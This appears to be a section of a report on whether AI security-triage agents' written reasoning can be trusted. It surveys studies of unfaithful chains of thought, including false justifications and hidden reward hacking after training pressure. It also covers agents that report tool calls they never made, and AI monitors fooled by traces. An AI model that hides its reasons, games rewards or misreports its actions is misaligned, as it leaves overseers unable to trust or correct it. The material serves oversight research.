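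Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic's researchers published in April 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

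In triage, an old ticket can act as a hint. An agent may find one in which someone closed a similar alert as benign, copy that verdict, and then cite the VPN as the reason. The analyst would believe that the agent had examined the evidence independently, when it had repeated a colleague's decision that may have been wrong.

However, counting mentions is a crude test. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures. In the triage example, the old ticket might prompt the agent to check whether the address belongs to a VPN, and the result might decide the verdict. The trace would then give a real reason for the verdict without mentioning the ticket.

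The models in the 2025 experiment are also old by now. The percentages are useful mainly as proof that a fluent trace can leave out something decisive, not as an estimate of how often a late-2026 triage agent does this.

### Editing the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. Khanzadeh (2026) did this in *Project Ariadne* with an agent based on GPT-4o. A program replaced the first step of the agent's reasoning with one that contradicted it, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged how similar the old and new answers were.

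| Type of question | Answer stayed essentially the same |
|---|---|
| Science | 96% |
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Mathematics | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans aren't causing climate change, and it still reached nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the agent relies on what it already knows and that its reasoning is largely theater.

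The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The agent wrote new steps after the altered one, and Khanzadeh observes that it often identified the contradiction and returned to its original assessment. If the agent writes a correction and then answers in line with it, the new trace may be faithful. The result shows only that the first step wasn't necessary for the answer.

The size of the study is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 traces. The percentages in the table can't all come from 30 traces, because a rate of 96% on science requires at least 23 questions and a rate of 92% on general knowledge requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

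The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is more informative than the percentages. GPT-4o already knew the usual answer to many of the factual questions, but it had to work from the written steps to do a calculation. Triage includes both recall and calculation. An agent can recognize a common alert type at once and give the usual verdict, but it may need written steps to put 40 logins from three time zones in order and check whether any overlap.

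A similar edit to the two-country trace would replace the sentence about the VPN with one saying the address belongs to no VPN service. If the agent then escalated the alert, the VPN had mattered. If it still dismissed the alert, the 14 earlier logins might have been enough on their own. An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness when a trace gives more than one reason.

### A faithful trace can still fool the person or model reading it

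Even if a SOC could be sure that its agent's traces were faithful, it would still need a reader who could tell good reasoning from bad. Researchers define monitorability as whether a reader, human or AI, can detect a particular problem from a model's output. Li and colleagues tested monitorability separately from faithfulness on the security task of finding vulnerabilities in program code.

Researchers asked a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters to decide whether each of 200 pieces of code contained a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. To look for a link between the model's written reasoning and its internal computation, they identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the statement that a vulnerability existed, then suppressed it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random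 patterns. The statement also disappeared from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained it.

This is modest evidence that the pattern behind the written statement helped produce the verdict. It doesn't establish that whole traces were faithful, and Li and colleagues say so.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53%. The jury did little better on traces from two larger models.

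One of the jury's mistakes concerned null characters, which mark the end of a text in the C programming language. According to the DeepSeek model's output, null characters hidden inside a text would make one function underestimate the memory that two others needed, and an attacker could exploit the resulting overflow. All three functions stop at the same null character, so this overflow can't happen. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

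The jury failed even though it had been given all the information it needed. An independent expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the task wasn't hopeless for people. When the researchers told the jury to quote code for every condition that a vulnerability required, it erred in the opposite direction and graded almost no analysis as correct.

In some products, one model reviews another's triage. If the reviewing model accepts a bad explanation of the two-country alert, making that explanation more faithful won't help. Better reviewing models will probably reduce the problem. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better than the jurors here, the best of which, GPT-5.4, is no longer the strongest model available. They add that once a reviewer surpasses the humans who grade it, agreement with those humans can't prove that it is right,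 so its conclusions have to be checked another way, such as by running the supposed exploit.

Their second experiment illustrates the opposite situation, in which a reviewer succeeds but the trace may not be the reason. The DeepSeek model answered 398 multiple-choice questions, some of which included a note that an expert endorsed a wrong option. For example, the model correctly identified a history passage as about pilgrimage, but switched to an answer about trade routes when the question included a note that a Stanford professor preferred it.

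In a small test, a reviewing model correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether the endorsement had changed the answer, but the final answers alone were enough to sort them. The traces mentioned the endorsement in 73% of the cases the researchers selected. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that those traces correctly described how the endorsement affected the model.

An AI reviewer in a SOC might do equally well for the same reason. If it catches bad dismissals of two-country alerts, it may be reacting to the unfamiliar address in the alert and ignoring the agent's explanation. A SOC can test this by giving the reviewer the same cases with and without the trace.

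### How training changes what models write

Developers train models partly by rewarding good results. If the reward also depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to write whatever earns the reward. Google measured this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

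The training penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same, so the pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the increase in omissions.

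Someone who read only the traces would have thought the model was improving. A triage vendor could create the same problem without meaning to. If it trains an agent on analysts' ratings of its explanations, the agent may learn which explanations analysts like. Training the agent on whether its verdicts proved correct would avoid rewarding style, but the vendor would have to find out which verdicts were correct.

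Accidental exposure of this kind has also occurred in production models, with less clear effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward system, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI reported a similar accident in several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI's experience suggests that a small amount of this pressure may have little effect, unlike the strong pressure in Google's run.

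Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, even if nobody penalizes it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what appears in it. The first improves as a model gets better at predicting text during initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

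Evidence from released models supports this. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

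A new model may give a SOC better verdicts but traces that reveal less about how it reached them. If the vendor replaces the model behind its agent, what analysts learned from reading the old traces may no longer apply.

Training can also make reasoning traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their own output. This restored some monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also improved monitorability in models that had not been degraded. Because the method needs neither a monitor nor labeled examples, the model isn't trained to suit a particular reader. We don't yet know whether the method would make a triage agent's traces more useful, and a trace can be informative about a verdict without making the verdict more accurate.

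### When written reasoning is informative

Traces still have some value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended using written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that its value might be fragile. The strongest evidence for relying on traces comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, discusses work at Google DeepMind in which the chain of thought was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. The mathematics result in Project Ariadne fits this finding.

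In triage, the trace should be most informative when an agent has to combine several facts. Suppose the verdict on the two-country alert depended on whether the Madrid session ended before the Singapore session began, and one system recorded local time while the other recorded UTC. The agent would have to convert the times before comparing them. If it wrote in the trace that 9:47 in Singapore was also 9:47 in Madrid, the analyst would probably have found the actual cause of a wrong verdict and could correct it in seconds.

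Traces can also help when they aren't faithful. An agent's reasoning may mention a failed search or rely on an address that the analyst recognizes as wrong. The analyst can follow up either clue without knowing what produced the verdict.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can detect misbehavior far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But seeing the reasoning doesn't always help. Exame describes a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

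Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of records behind it isn't public. The chain of thought may have contained excuses that persuaded the reviewer. The institute has also pointed out that related models can share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the raw reasoning, so a model from another company might have done better. A SOC that adds traces to its review process should still measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes, since the traces could also cause them to catch fewer.

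### How much a convincing trace should change an analyst's confidence

Right verdicts usually come with convincing traces. That isn't enough to make a convincing trace good evidence, because wrong verdicts may come with convincing traces almost as often. What matters is the ratio between the two:

**P(convincing trace | right verdict) ÷ P(convincing trace | wrong verdict)**

The likelihood ratio is the share of right verdicts whose traces the analyst finds convincing, divided by the same share for wrong verdicts. If it equals 1, the analyst has learned nothing about the verdict from being convinced. The higher it is above 1, the more the analyst's confidence in the verdict should rise.

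Suppose an agent dismisses 1,000 alerts, 920 of them correctly. This 92% matches Direct-Prompt's rate in ALERT-BENCH, and the other figures are invented. Analysts find the trace convincing for 95% of the correct dismissals and 85% of the wrong ones. An outside check, such as confirming that the Singapore login came from the employee's own company laptop, also passes 95% of the correct dismissals but only 20% of the wrong ones.

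| | Convincing trace | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Right dismissals that pass | 874 of 920 | 874 of 920 |
| Wrong dismissals that pass | 68 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.12 | 4.75 |
| Share of passing dismissals that are right | 93% | 98% |
| Share of failing dismissals that are wrong | 21% | 58% |

The same result follows from the odds. A 92% probability that the dismissal is right is equivalent to odds of 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.12 gives about 12.9 to 1, or 93%, and multiplying by 4.75 gives about 55 to 1, or 98%. Reading a convincing trace should therefore raise an analyst's confidence by less than one percentage point. The actual increase may well be larger, since explanations can persuade people without helping them judge.

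An unconvincing trace would be more useful than a convincing one. In the example, 21% of dismissals with unconvincing traces are wrong, compared with 8% of all dismissals. It makes sense for analysts to treat an unconvincing trace as a reason to investigate, while giving little weight to a convincing one.

Published experiments allow an estimate of the highest possible ratio for some AI reviewers. In Li and colleagues' vulnerability test, the jury graded only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and accepted the other 30 at least in part. Even if it had accepted every good analysis, the ratio for its acceptance would have been at most 34 ÷ 30, or 1.13, which is close to the invented figure. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, the ratio for a pass could have been up to 5.3 when the reviewer saw only the actions, and at most 2.0 when it also saw the reasoning. The true ratios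 would be lower if the reviewers also rejected some good work. These tests weren't about triage, so a SOC shouldn't use these numbers for its own reviewer, but they show that a ratio near 1 is realistic.

In the earlier example with 100,000 alerts, where attacks were rare, the agent dismissed 99,800 harmless alerts and 40 attack alerts. If analysts reopened every dismissal with an unconvincing trace, they would recover 6 of the 40 attack alerts and reopen 4,990 harmless ones. If they used the outside check instead, they would recover 32 attack alerts and reopen the same number of harmless ones. Even with the outside check, they would reopen about 157 alerts for every attack alert they recovered.

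Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of several checks only if the checks don't tend to fail on the same alerts. Asking an agent to explain its verdict again usually doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that mistook an intruder's 14 logins for the employee's habit will probably repeat the mistake. Phoning the employee could expose the mistake because the employee has information that the agent never had.

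The ratio also depends on who reads the trace and what kind of alert it concerns. An analyst who knows the company forbids commercial VPNs would reject the two-country explanation, while a new colleague might accept it. To estimate the ratio for its own analysts, a SOC would have to show them traces for verdicts it already knows are right or wrong, without telling them which are which.

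## Whether stated reasons match the evidence in detection tasks

To judge an AI's stated reasons, someone has to know both the right answer and what the evidence pointed to. A SOC rarely knows either while triaging an alert. Researchers can know both if they plant false evidence or use cases that experts have already solved.

### Four detectors, some of them wrong

A triage agent usually reads other tools' reports on network traffic and rarely examines the raw traffic itself. Those tools can fail or produce conflicting reports. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested how well language models reconcile such reports.

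Three of four detectors labeled recorded network connections as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Two of these were highly accurate classifiers, and the third was a small set of learned rules that stood in for a traditional detection tool. The fourth detector could only label a connection normal or unusual, and was right 81% of the time. Zhang then replaced the reports of one, two or three detectors with the same false label, which was "benign" for an attack and some kind of attack for a harmless connection. The model saw each detector's label and stated confidence, and had to name the type of traffic or abstain, which would pass the connection to a person.

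| Detectors wrong | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Vote weighted by past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 64–72% | 50–54% | 98% |
| 2 | 29–34% | 16–21% | 53–55% |
| 3 | 7–8% | 0% | 7% |

The ranges cover one version of the test in which the same detectors failed throughout and another in which the failing detectors changed over time.

In the table, Zhang counted abstentions as errors. When one detector was wrong, the models adopted the false label at most 2% of the time, and their other errors were mainly abstentions. An abstention wastes an analyst's time but doesn't hide an attack. When three detectors were wrong, the models adopted the false label in 39% to 52% of cases. Most of the test connections were attacks, so this usually meant labeling an attack harmless.

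The bottom row is an unfair test of reasoning because a model given three false reports that agree and one true report has almost no basis for choosing between them. The weighted vote does no better. The row for one faulty detector is stronger evidence against the models, because a simple formula handled that case almost perfectly. The models also struggled when no detector was faulty. On 300 connections where the working detectors disagreed, Llama abstained 63% of the time, while the weighted vote was at least 99% accurate.

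In this part of the study, the models' written reasons seem to reflect how they made their decisions. When models adopted a false label, 95% of their rationales cited the number of detectors that agreed, and when they abstained, 94% cited conflict between detectors. Zhang concludes that the models were in effect counting detectors, which roughly matches the reasons they gave.

### Citing the right check for the wrong answer

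Zhang then added a check that the faulty detectors couldn't affect. It compares raw measurements of a connection with thousands of known examples and scores how closely the connection resembles each type of traffic. On its own, the check identified every test connection correctly. The models saw its scores for the leading candidates, along with a warning that agreement among tools is not proof.

Accuracy improved a great deal, but in one version of the system the models still adopted the false label 307 times, even though the check had pointed to the true answer each time. In 88% of these cases, or about 270, the rationale cited the check in support of the false label. One rationale cited the check as supporting "Benign over DDoS" when the check had favored DDoS and the connection belonged to a DDoS attack, a flood of traffic from many machines.

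An analyst would probably find such a rationale convincing because it cites an independent source and a result, and its conclusion would follow from that result. Only the result is wrong, and the analyst can't discover this except by looking at the score.

This version of the system may exaggerate the problem. It weighted the detectors by their estimated reliability, and when the same two detectors failed throughout, the weighting left the true answer off the model's shortlist in about 40% of the cases passed to the model. A simpler version without the weighting kept the true answer on the list 99.5% of the time under the same failures, and the models adopted the false label only 100 times, 94 of them by Llama. But 91% of the rationales for those 100 answers still cited the check, which had been right every time.

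Zhang also tried a fixed rule in place of the model. The rule takes the two most likely labels and picks the one with the higher score, but abstains if the connection doesn't clearly resemble known examples of either. It never adopted a false label. It couldn't make the models' mistake because it compares the two scores directly, without putting the result into words. It also doesn't use the number of detectors favoring each label once it has its two candidates. A model was more accurate than the rule only when three detectors were wrong, because the rule then abstained more often. In that condition, Qwen reached 87–88% and the rule 80–83%.

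A rationale alone can't show whether a model misread the score or based its answer on the detectors and justified it afterward. A follow-up test suggests misreading. Zhang rewrote the prompt to state the check's result in words, such as "supports DoS", and required the model to repeat that result before answering. The models then adopted a false label only twice. Both times, Llama repeated the correct result but overruled it because two detectors agreed with high confidence. Zhang wrote this prompt after seeing the earlier errors, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data.

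The check can also be wrong. When Zhang mislabeled 5% to 30% of the check's reference examples, its accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%, and the system sometimes overruled four correct detectors. When the check was wrong, the rule abstained about 90% of the time, while Qwen almost always adopted the wrong answer.

Zhang draws four design rules from these results:

- Treat the confidence that a tool reports as untrusted, and don't let estimates of reliability eliminate an answer before the system has tested it.
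- Give the model independent evidence as a plain result. Withhold summaries computed from the tools' own reports, because the model may take them for additional evidence.
- Keep a source of evidence that the tools can't alter, such as raw traffic, and measure its accuracy.
- Use a language model only where the tools conflict, and prefer a fixed rule where one is good enough.

The percentages probably won't apply to a working SOC. The tests used small open models from 2024, laboratory traffic from 2017, and artificial faults in which every failed detector gave the same false answer. Current frontier models would probably misread far fewer scores. Even so, the rules take little effort to follow, and a SOC can easily test whether its own agent reports its tools' results correctly.

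### Deference to reassuring tools

More recent models also accept false evidence, especially when it is reassuring. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in code using notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The researchers used pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw fixed. The notes listed risky operations and the safety checks that protected each one.

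For some flawed functions, the researchers supplied a false assurance that the missing check existed, and for some fixed functions, a false warning that the check was missing. A model could identify either claim as false by reading the code. For example, one false assurance was that line 12 checks a value, but that line only exits the function.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. Liu and Gao then tested seven other models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7 Max. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points, while false alarms didn't significantly hurt any.

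The models' written answers differed in the same way. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. It often repeated an assurance as fact, writing that the notes "confirm" something it hadn't checked. When Liu and Gao asked it only to verify the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was capable of checking them. But qwen-plus, an Alibaba model, disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

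The result is worrying for alert triage, although the experiment wasn't about triage. Dismissing an alert usually depends on assurances, such as an address's clean reputation or a note that someone approved a change. An agent that behaved like these models would examine evidence of an attack most closely and accept the evidence for closing the alert.

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. For the two most promising, the table gives the share of flawed functions detected despite false assurances.

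| Change | Model and functions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | DeepSeek, original set | 64% | 82% |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | DeepSeek, new set | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Verify each note separately and show which failed | DeepSeek, new set | 54% | 66% |
| Verify each note separately and show which failed | qwen-plus, new set | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

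Rewording the notes worked very well on the original functions but less well on new ones. A SOC that adjusts its agent's instructions until they work on last month's alerts could likewise overestimate how well they will work on future alerts. Separate verification worked better on new functions but required a second call to the model. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even where the line contradicted the note. Removing the refuted notes helped less than marking them as refuted.

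These models had all the code they needed to refute a false note, but a triage agent may have to consult another system to do so, as with the cover stories in Canale's simulation.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on vulnerable code rested on invented facts or faulty causal reasoning. A test that scores only verdicts would count these as successes, although the same reasoning could fail in other cases.

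Having another model grade the reasoning may not solve this. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which the model under review lays out its reasoning in a fixed format that software can largely check against the code. AI judges missed 87% of the flaws that VERA detected mechanically. That figure covers only flaws VERA can detect, and the judges may do better on others. Still, it suggests that software should do as much of the checking as it can.

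### What software can check without trusting the model

Software can check an investigation record to confirm that each query the agent cites ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared agents' answers with logs of their tool calls on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The main cause was the software around the model, which let the model write a tool request and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the request. One model called tools in 61% of runs under this arrangement and 93.5% under a standard interface. The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but a buyer can ask a vendor whether its software allows the same thing.

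*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a safeguard against agents citing tool calls that never happened. The program that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model never sees, so a made-up call has no valid receipt.

Gurram also simulated queries that run properly but search for the wrong thing, by secretly changing one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Three AI judges that compared the same answers with a description of each task found a rise of only 2.5 points, because an answer about the wrong city can look reasonable. The log showed which city the tool had looked up.

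In triage, the equivalent details are machines, accounts and times. Software can extract these from the record and list what the agent searched. A SOC that knows which sources matter for an alert type can then see what the agent left out. In the earlier two-country login alert, the list would show that the agent never opened the mail log. The record would also show when an agent dismissed an alert after finding nothing, a pattern Tsegai and colleagues linked to missed attacks.

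Software can also check citations. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which handles money-laundering alerts, gives every piece of evidence an identifier and requires each paragraph to cite at least one. If a draft cites evidence that doesn't exist or gives a total that conflicts with the evidence, the software returns it to the model with a description of the error. The model must also list contradicting and missing evidence separately, so an investigator can see what remains unknown.

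Evidence that a model cites can appear word for word in its input without supporting the model's claim. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), all the cited evidence passed this test, which the paper describes as only a syntactic check. The researchers therefore also tested whether the evidence affected the model's decisions. Keeping only the cited evidence preserved about 96% of decisions, and removing it reversed 73%, so it evidently influenced most of them.

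Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a genuine citation and a genuine log can still be attached to the wrong claim. Their software links each claim to the exact passage it cites, the steps that produced it, and the version of the source that the agent saw. This would help an analyst find the cited passage quickly, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

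*MARS* (2026) uses a fixed formula to turn a model's claims about a suspicious program into a malware score. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but a false claim will produce the same wrong score each time.

*AgentSpy* (2026) notes that ordinary agent logs miss some activity because they treat each command as a single action, although one command can start several programs. It records activity at the operating-system level instead. A SOC needs these records mainly if its agent can run code, and much less if the agent can only send database queries.

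Crude checks can block correct answers. Gurram tested a monitor that, among other things, withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. For GPT-4o-mini, only 24% of the answers withheld for this reason were wrong, compared with 56% of all its answers. This was partly because the monitor treated list numbering and fragments of dates as data.

### Comparing an agent's account with its actions

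Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose running this kind of comparison after every investigation. The agent records what it wanted to learn at each step, which tool it used, and what it concluded. Three separate programs log its tool requests, shell commands and file changes where the agent can read the logs but can't alter them. Another program then looks for calls the agent reported but never made, calls it made but didn't report, and inputs that differ between the two accounts. It combines the results into a fidelity score from 0 to 1.

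Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. A triage agent with this fault could correctly report that it found nothing suspicious, but the analyst would wrongly believe it had searched the right network.

Most of the proposal is untested. Vispute and Kadam have tried their records on an agent that diagnoses system failures, but they have not published fidelity scores or figures on how often the agent's accounts differ from its actions. They say they plan to measure both.

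Gurram's experiment provides some evidence that comparing answers with logs works. The checking software and a majority of three human annotators disagreed on 18 of 85 runs. When Gurram checked these 18 against the correct tool results, the software was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were unclear. But the annotators had seen only a description of each task, while the software could work out the correct result. A SOC's software has no known correct result to check against, so it can only confirm that an agent described its searches accurately. The agent's intentions and conclusions are also self-reported, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge.

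### Automated review of written reports

Some automated reviewers examine only the finished report. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) describe one they built, MESSALA, in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* They reviewed 13 public guidelines, interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report, and turned the answers into a checklist. The checklist includes whether the report compares the activity with normal behavior and whether it gives evidence for each conclusion. A language model makes a quick assessment, turns the checklist items into detailed questions about the report, and combines the assessment and questions into scores and comments.

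The researchers planted defects in 44 good reports. They kept the conclusions but removed elements such as the reasons, the comparisons with normal behavior, or the recommended actions. MESSALA identified 38 of the defects (86%), nine of them only partially. A plain prompt with the same checklist identified 31.

One report dismissed traffic that resembled an attack on a known vulnerability as routine business activity. Under the plain prompt, the model accepted this explanation. MESSALA flagged the report for not explaining how the unusual patterns fitted legitimate traffic. This flag is useful because a busy analyst could easily let such a dismissal through.

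All 44 reports had defects, so the test can't measure how often MESSALA would criticize a sound report. Three experienced practitioners found its comments more useful than the plain prompt's but slightly less accurate, and one complained that it sometimes overemphasized minor issues. Its scores were only slightly closer to human experts' scores. With GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.64 for MESSALA and 0.63 for the plain prompt.

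MESSALA also has no access to the logs. It can flag a report that lacks a comparison with normal traffic, but it can't detect a comparison that the agent made up. A SOC that required its agent's reports to pass this review might get better-written reports without better investigations, so it would need to check the added statements against the logs.

### What readable rationales are good for

An investigation record is more useful for detecting a bad investigation than for confirming a good one. If the record shows that the agent searched the wrong account, the analyst can reject its dismissal of the alert without reading the rationale. But the verdict may still be wrong even when the record shows every search the analyst would have run.

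A fluent rationale is weak evidence that an investigation was sound, because a model can write equally well about a good one and a bad one. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of software vulnerability reports used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful analysis, until language models made it easy to produce. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports sent to cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, were low-quality AI output, and only about 5% of reports were valid. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its reward program in January 2026.

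The best argument for rationales is that they save time. A record may contain dozens of queries and thousands of log lines, and a rationale can direct the analyst to the few that mattered. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) argues that explanations can make investigations faster and more accurate, provided the explanations are accurate. Its average ratings for explanations ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, but it rated only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly identified. Ratings of explanations for missed attacks would be more informative about triage, because those explanations could persuade an analyst to close an alert about a real attack.

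Shorter rationales could save more time. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give three to five brief points instead of a long chain of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the models answered faster. An analyst can check five points much more easily than a page of text. But the researchers chose which points to keep by how strongly each affected the predicted label relative to its length. Selecting points this way, like summarizing, could drop a remark about evidence the agent couldn't see.

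Analysts can safely save time by relying on a rationale when each statement links to the result behind it, as in the earlier antivirus example. In Zhang's study, an analyst who opened such a link would have seen that the score favored DDoS rather than "benign". Links don't show which searches the agent skipped, so analysts also need a list of the searches it made, which software can extract from the record.

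## How teams test AI triage and decide what it may close

Vendors usually show that AI triage works by reporting how often the AI and human analysts reach the same verdict. This evidence is easy to collect because analysts already produce verdicts every day. Its strength depends on how the analysts reached their verdicts.

### A 99.7% agreement rate

Stellar Cyber, which sells a security operations platform, published results in August 2026 from customer trials of its triage agent. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), the trials ran for 124 days and covered 138,475 alerts. If the 99.7% match rate applies to all of them, the AI and the analysts disagreed on about 415 alerts. The announcement doesn't break these down, so they could be missed attacks, false alarms or a mixture.

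It's also unclear how many verdicts the AI gave. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that the agent closed 8,047 alerts, or 64% of its verdicts, and escalated another 1,875. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or one for every 11 alerts. But in its press release, Stellar Cyber applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts, which would mean the agent closed about 88,600. If the agreement rate covers only the 12,600 verdicts, there were about 38 disagreements.

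The press release calls the study independent but doesn't name an organization that ran it. The data come from reports customers submitted at the end of their trials. The chief executive of M-Theory Group praises the results in the release, and another Stellar Cyber announcement presents M-Theory as its partner in a joint security service. The mix of alerts is also uncertain. Stellar Cyber mentions models trained on phishing patterns, so emails that employees reported as suspicious may make up much of the sample.

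The analysts probably saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. According to Stellar Cyber's manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, the agent classifies alerts before anyone reviews them, and analysts then confirm or override its verdicts. The manual advises analysts to prioritize alerts marked true positive or inconclusive, but also to review those marked false positive regularly. If the trials worked this way and counted every unchanged verdict as agreement, the 99.7% agreement rate would include dismissals that nobody examined.

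Seeing the AI's verdict can also change what analysts find. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who saw a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without AI advice. The account is secondhand, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

The agent escalated 15% of alerts and disagreed with analysts on 0.3%. If the analysts had judged every alert independently and correctly, this would be a very good result. Even if every disagreement was a missed attack, the agent would have caught about 98% of attacks, assuming every escalation was real.

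Analysts and AI can make the same mistake independently. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) treats the 3CX breach as a warning about fast verdicts. In that 2023 attack, malware reached companies inside a genuine update to their phone software. An analyst and an AI that both trust updates from a known supplier would wrongly agree that an alert about the update was harmless.

Other headline figures are even harder to interpret. Rapid7 (2025) advertised a "99.93% benign alert closure rate", which could be the share of harmless alerts that its system closes or the share of closed alerts that were harmless. A system that closed every alert would score 100% on the first measure, and the second could be high simply because attacks are rare.

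In a more informative study, the Cloud Security Alliance randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two scenarios with or without AI, then compared their verdicts with known answers. Those with AI were 22% more accurate in one scenario and 29% more accurate in the other. The vendor Dropzone AI supported the study. The study tested people working with an AI, so its results don't show which alerts an AI could safely close alone.

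### Running AI and analysts in parallel

The research firm Gartner forecasts that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028 but that only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation", according to Help Net Security's *Gartner*. It is unclear whether the 15% refers to all large SOCs or only to those running pilots. According to the headline, which omits the condition about evaluation, only 15% will see results.

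Teams can test AI triage with a parallel run, in which the AI and the analysts triage the same alerts without seeing each other's verdicts. A senior analyst then investigates the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the AI. The senior analyst should also investigate some of the alerts that both dismissed, since both may have made the same mistake.

The SOC should report results separately for alerts that turn out to be attacks, because otherwise thousands of easy dismissals will hide a few serious misses. A parallel run also measures how many attacks the analysts miss, which gives the SOC a fair standard for judging the AI.

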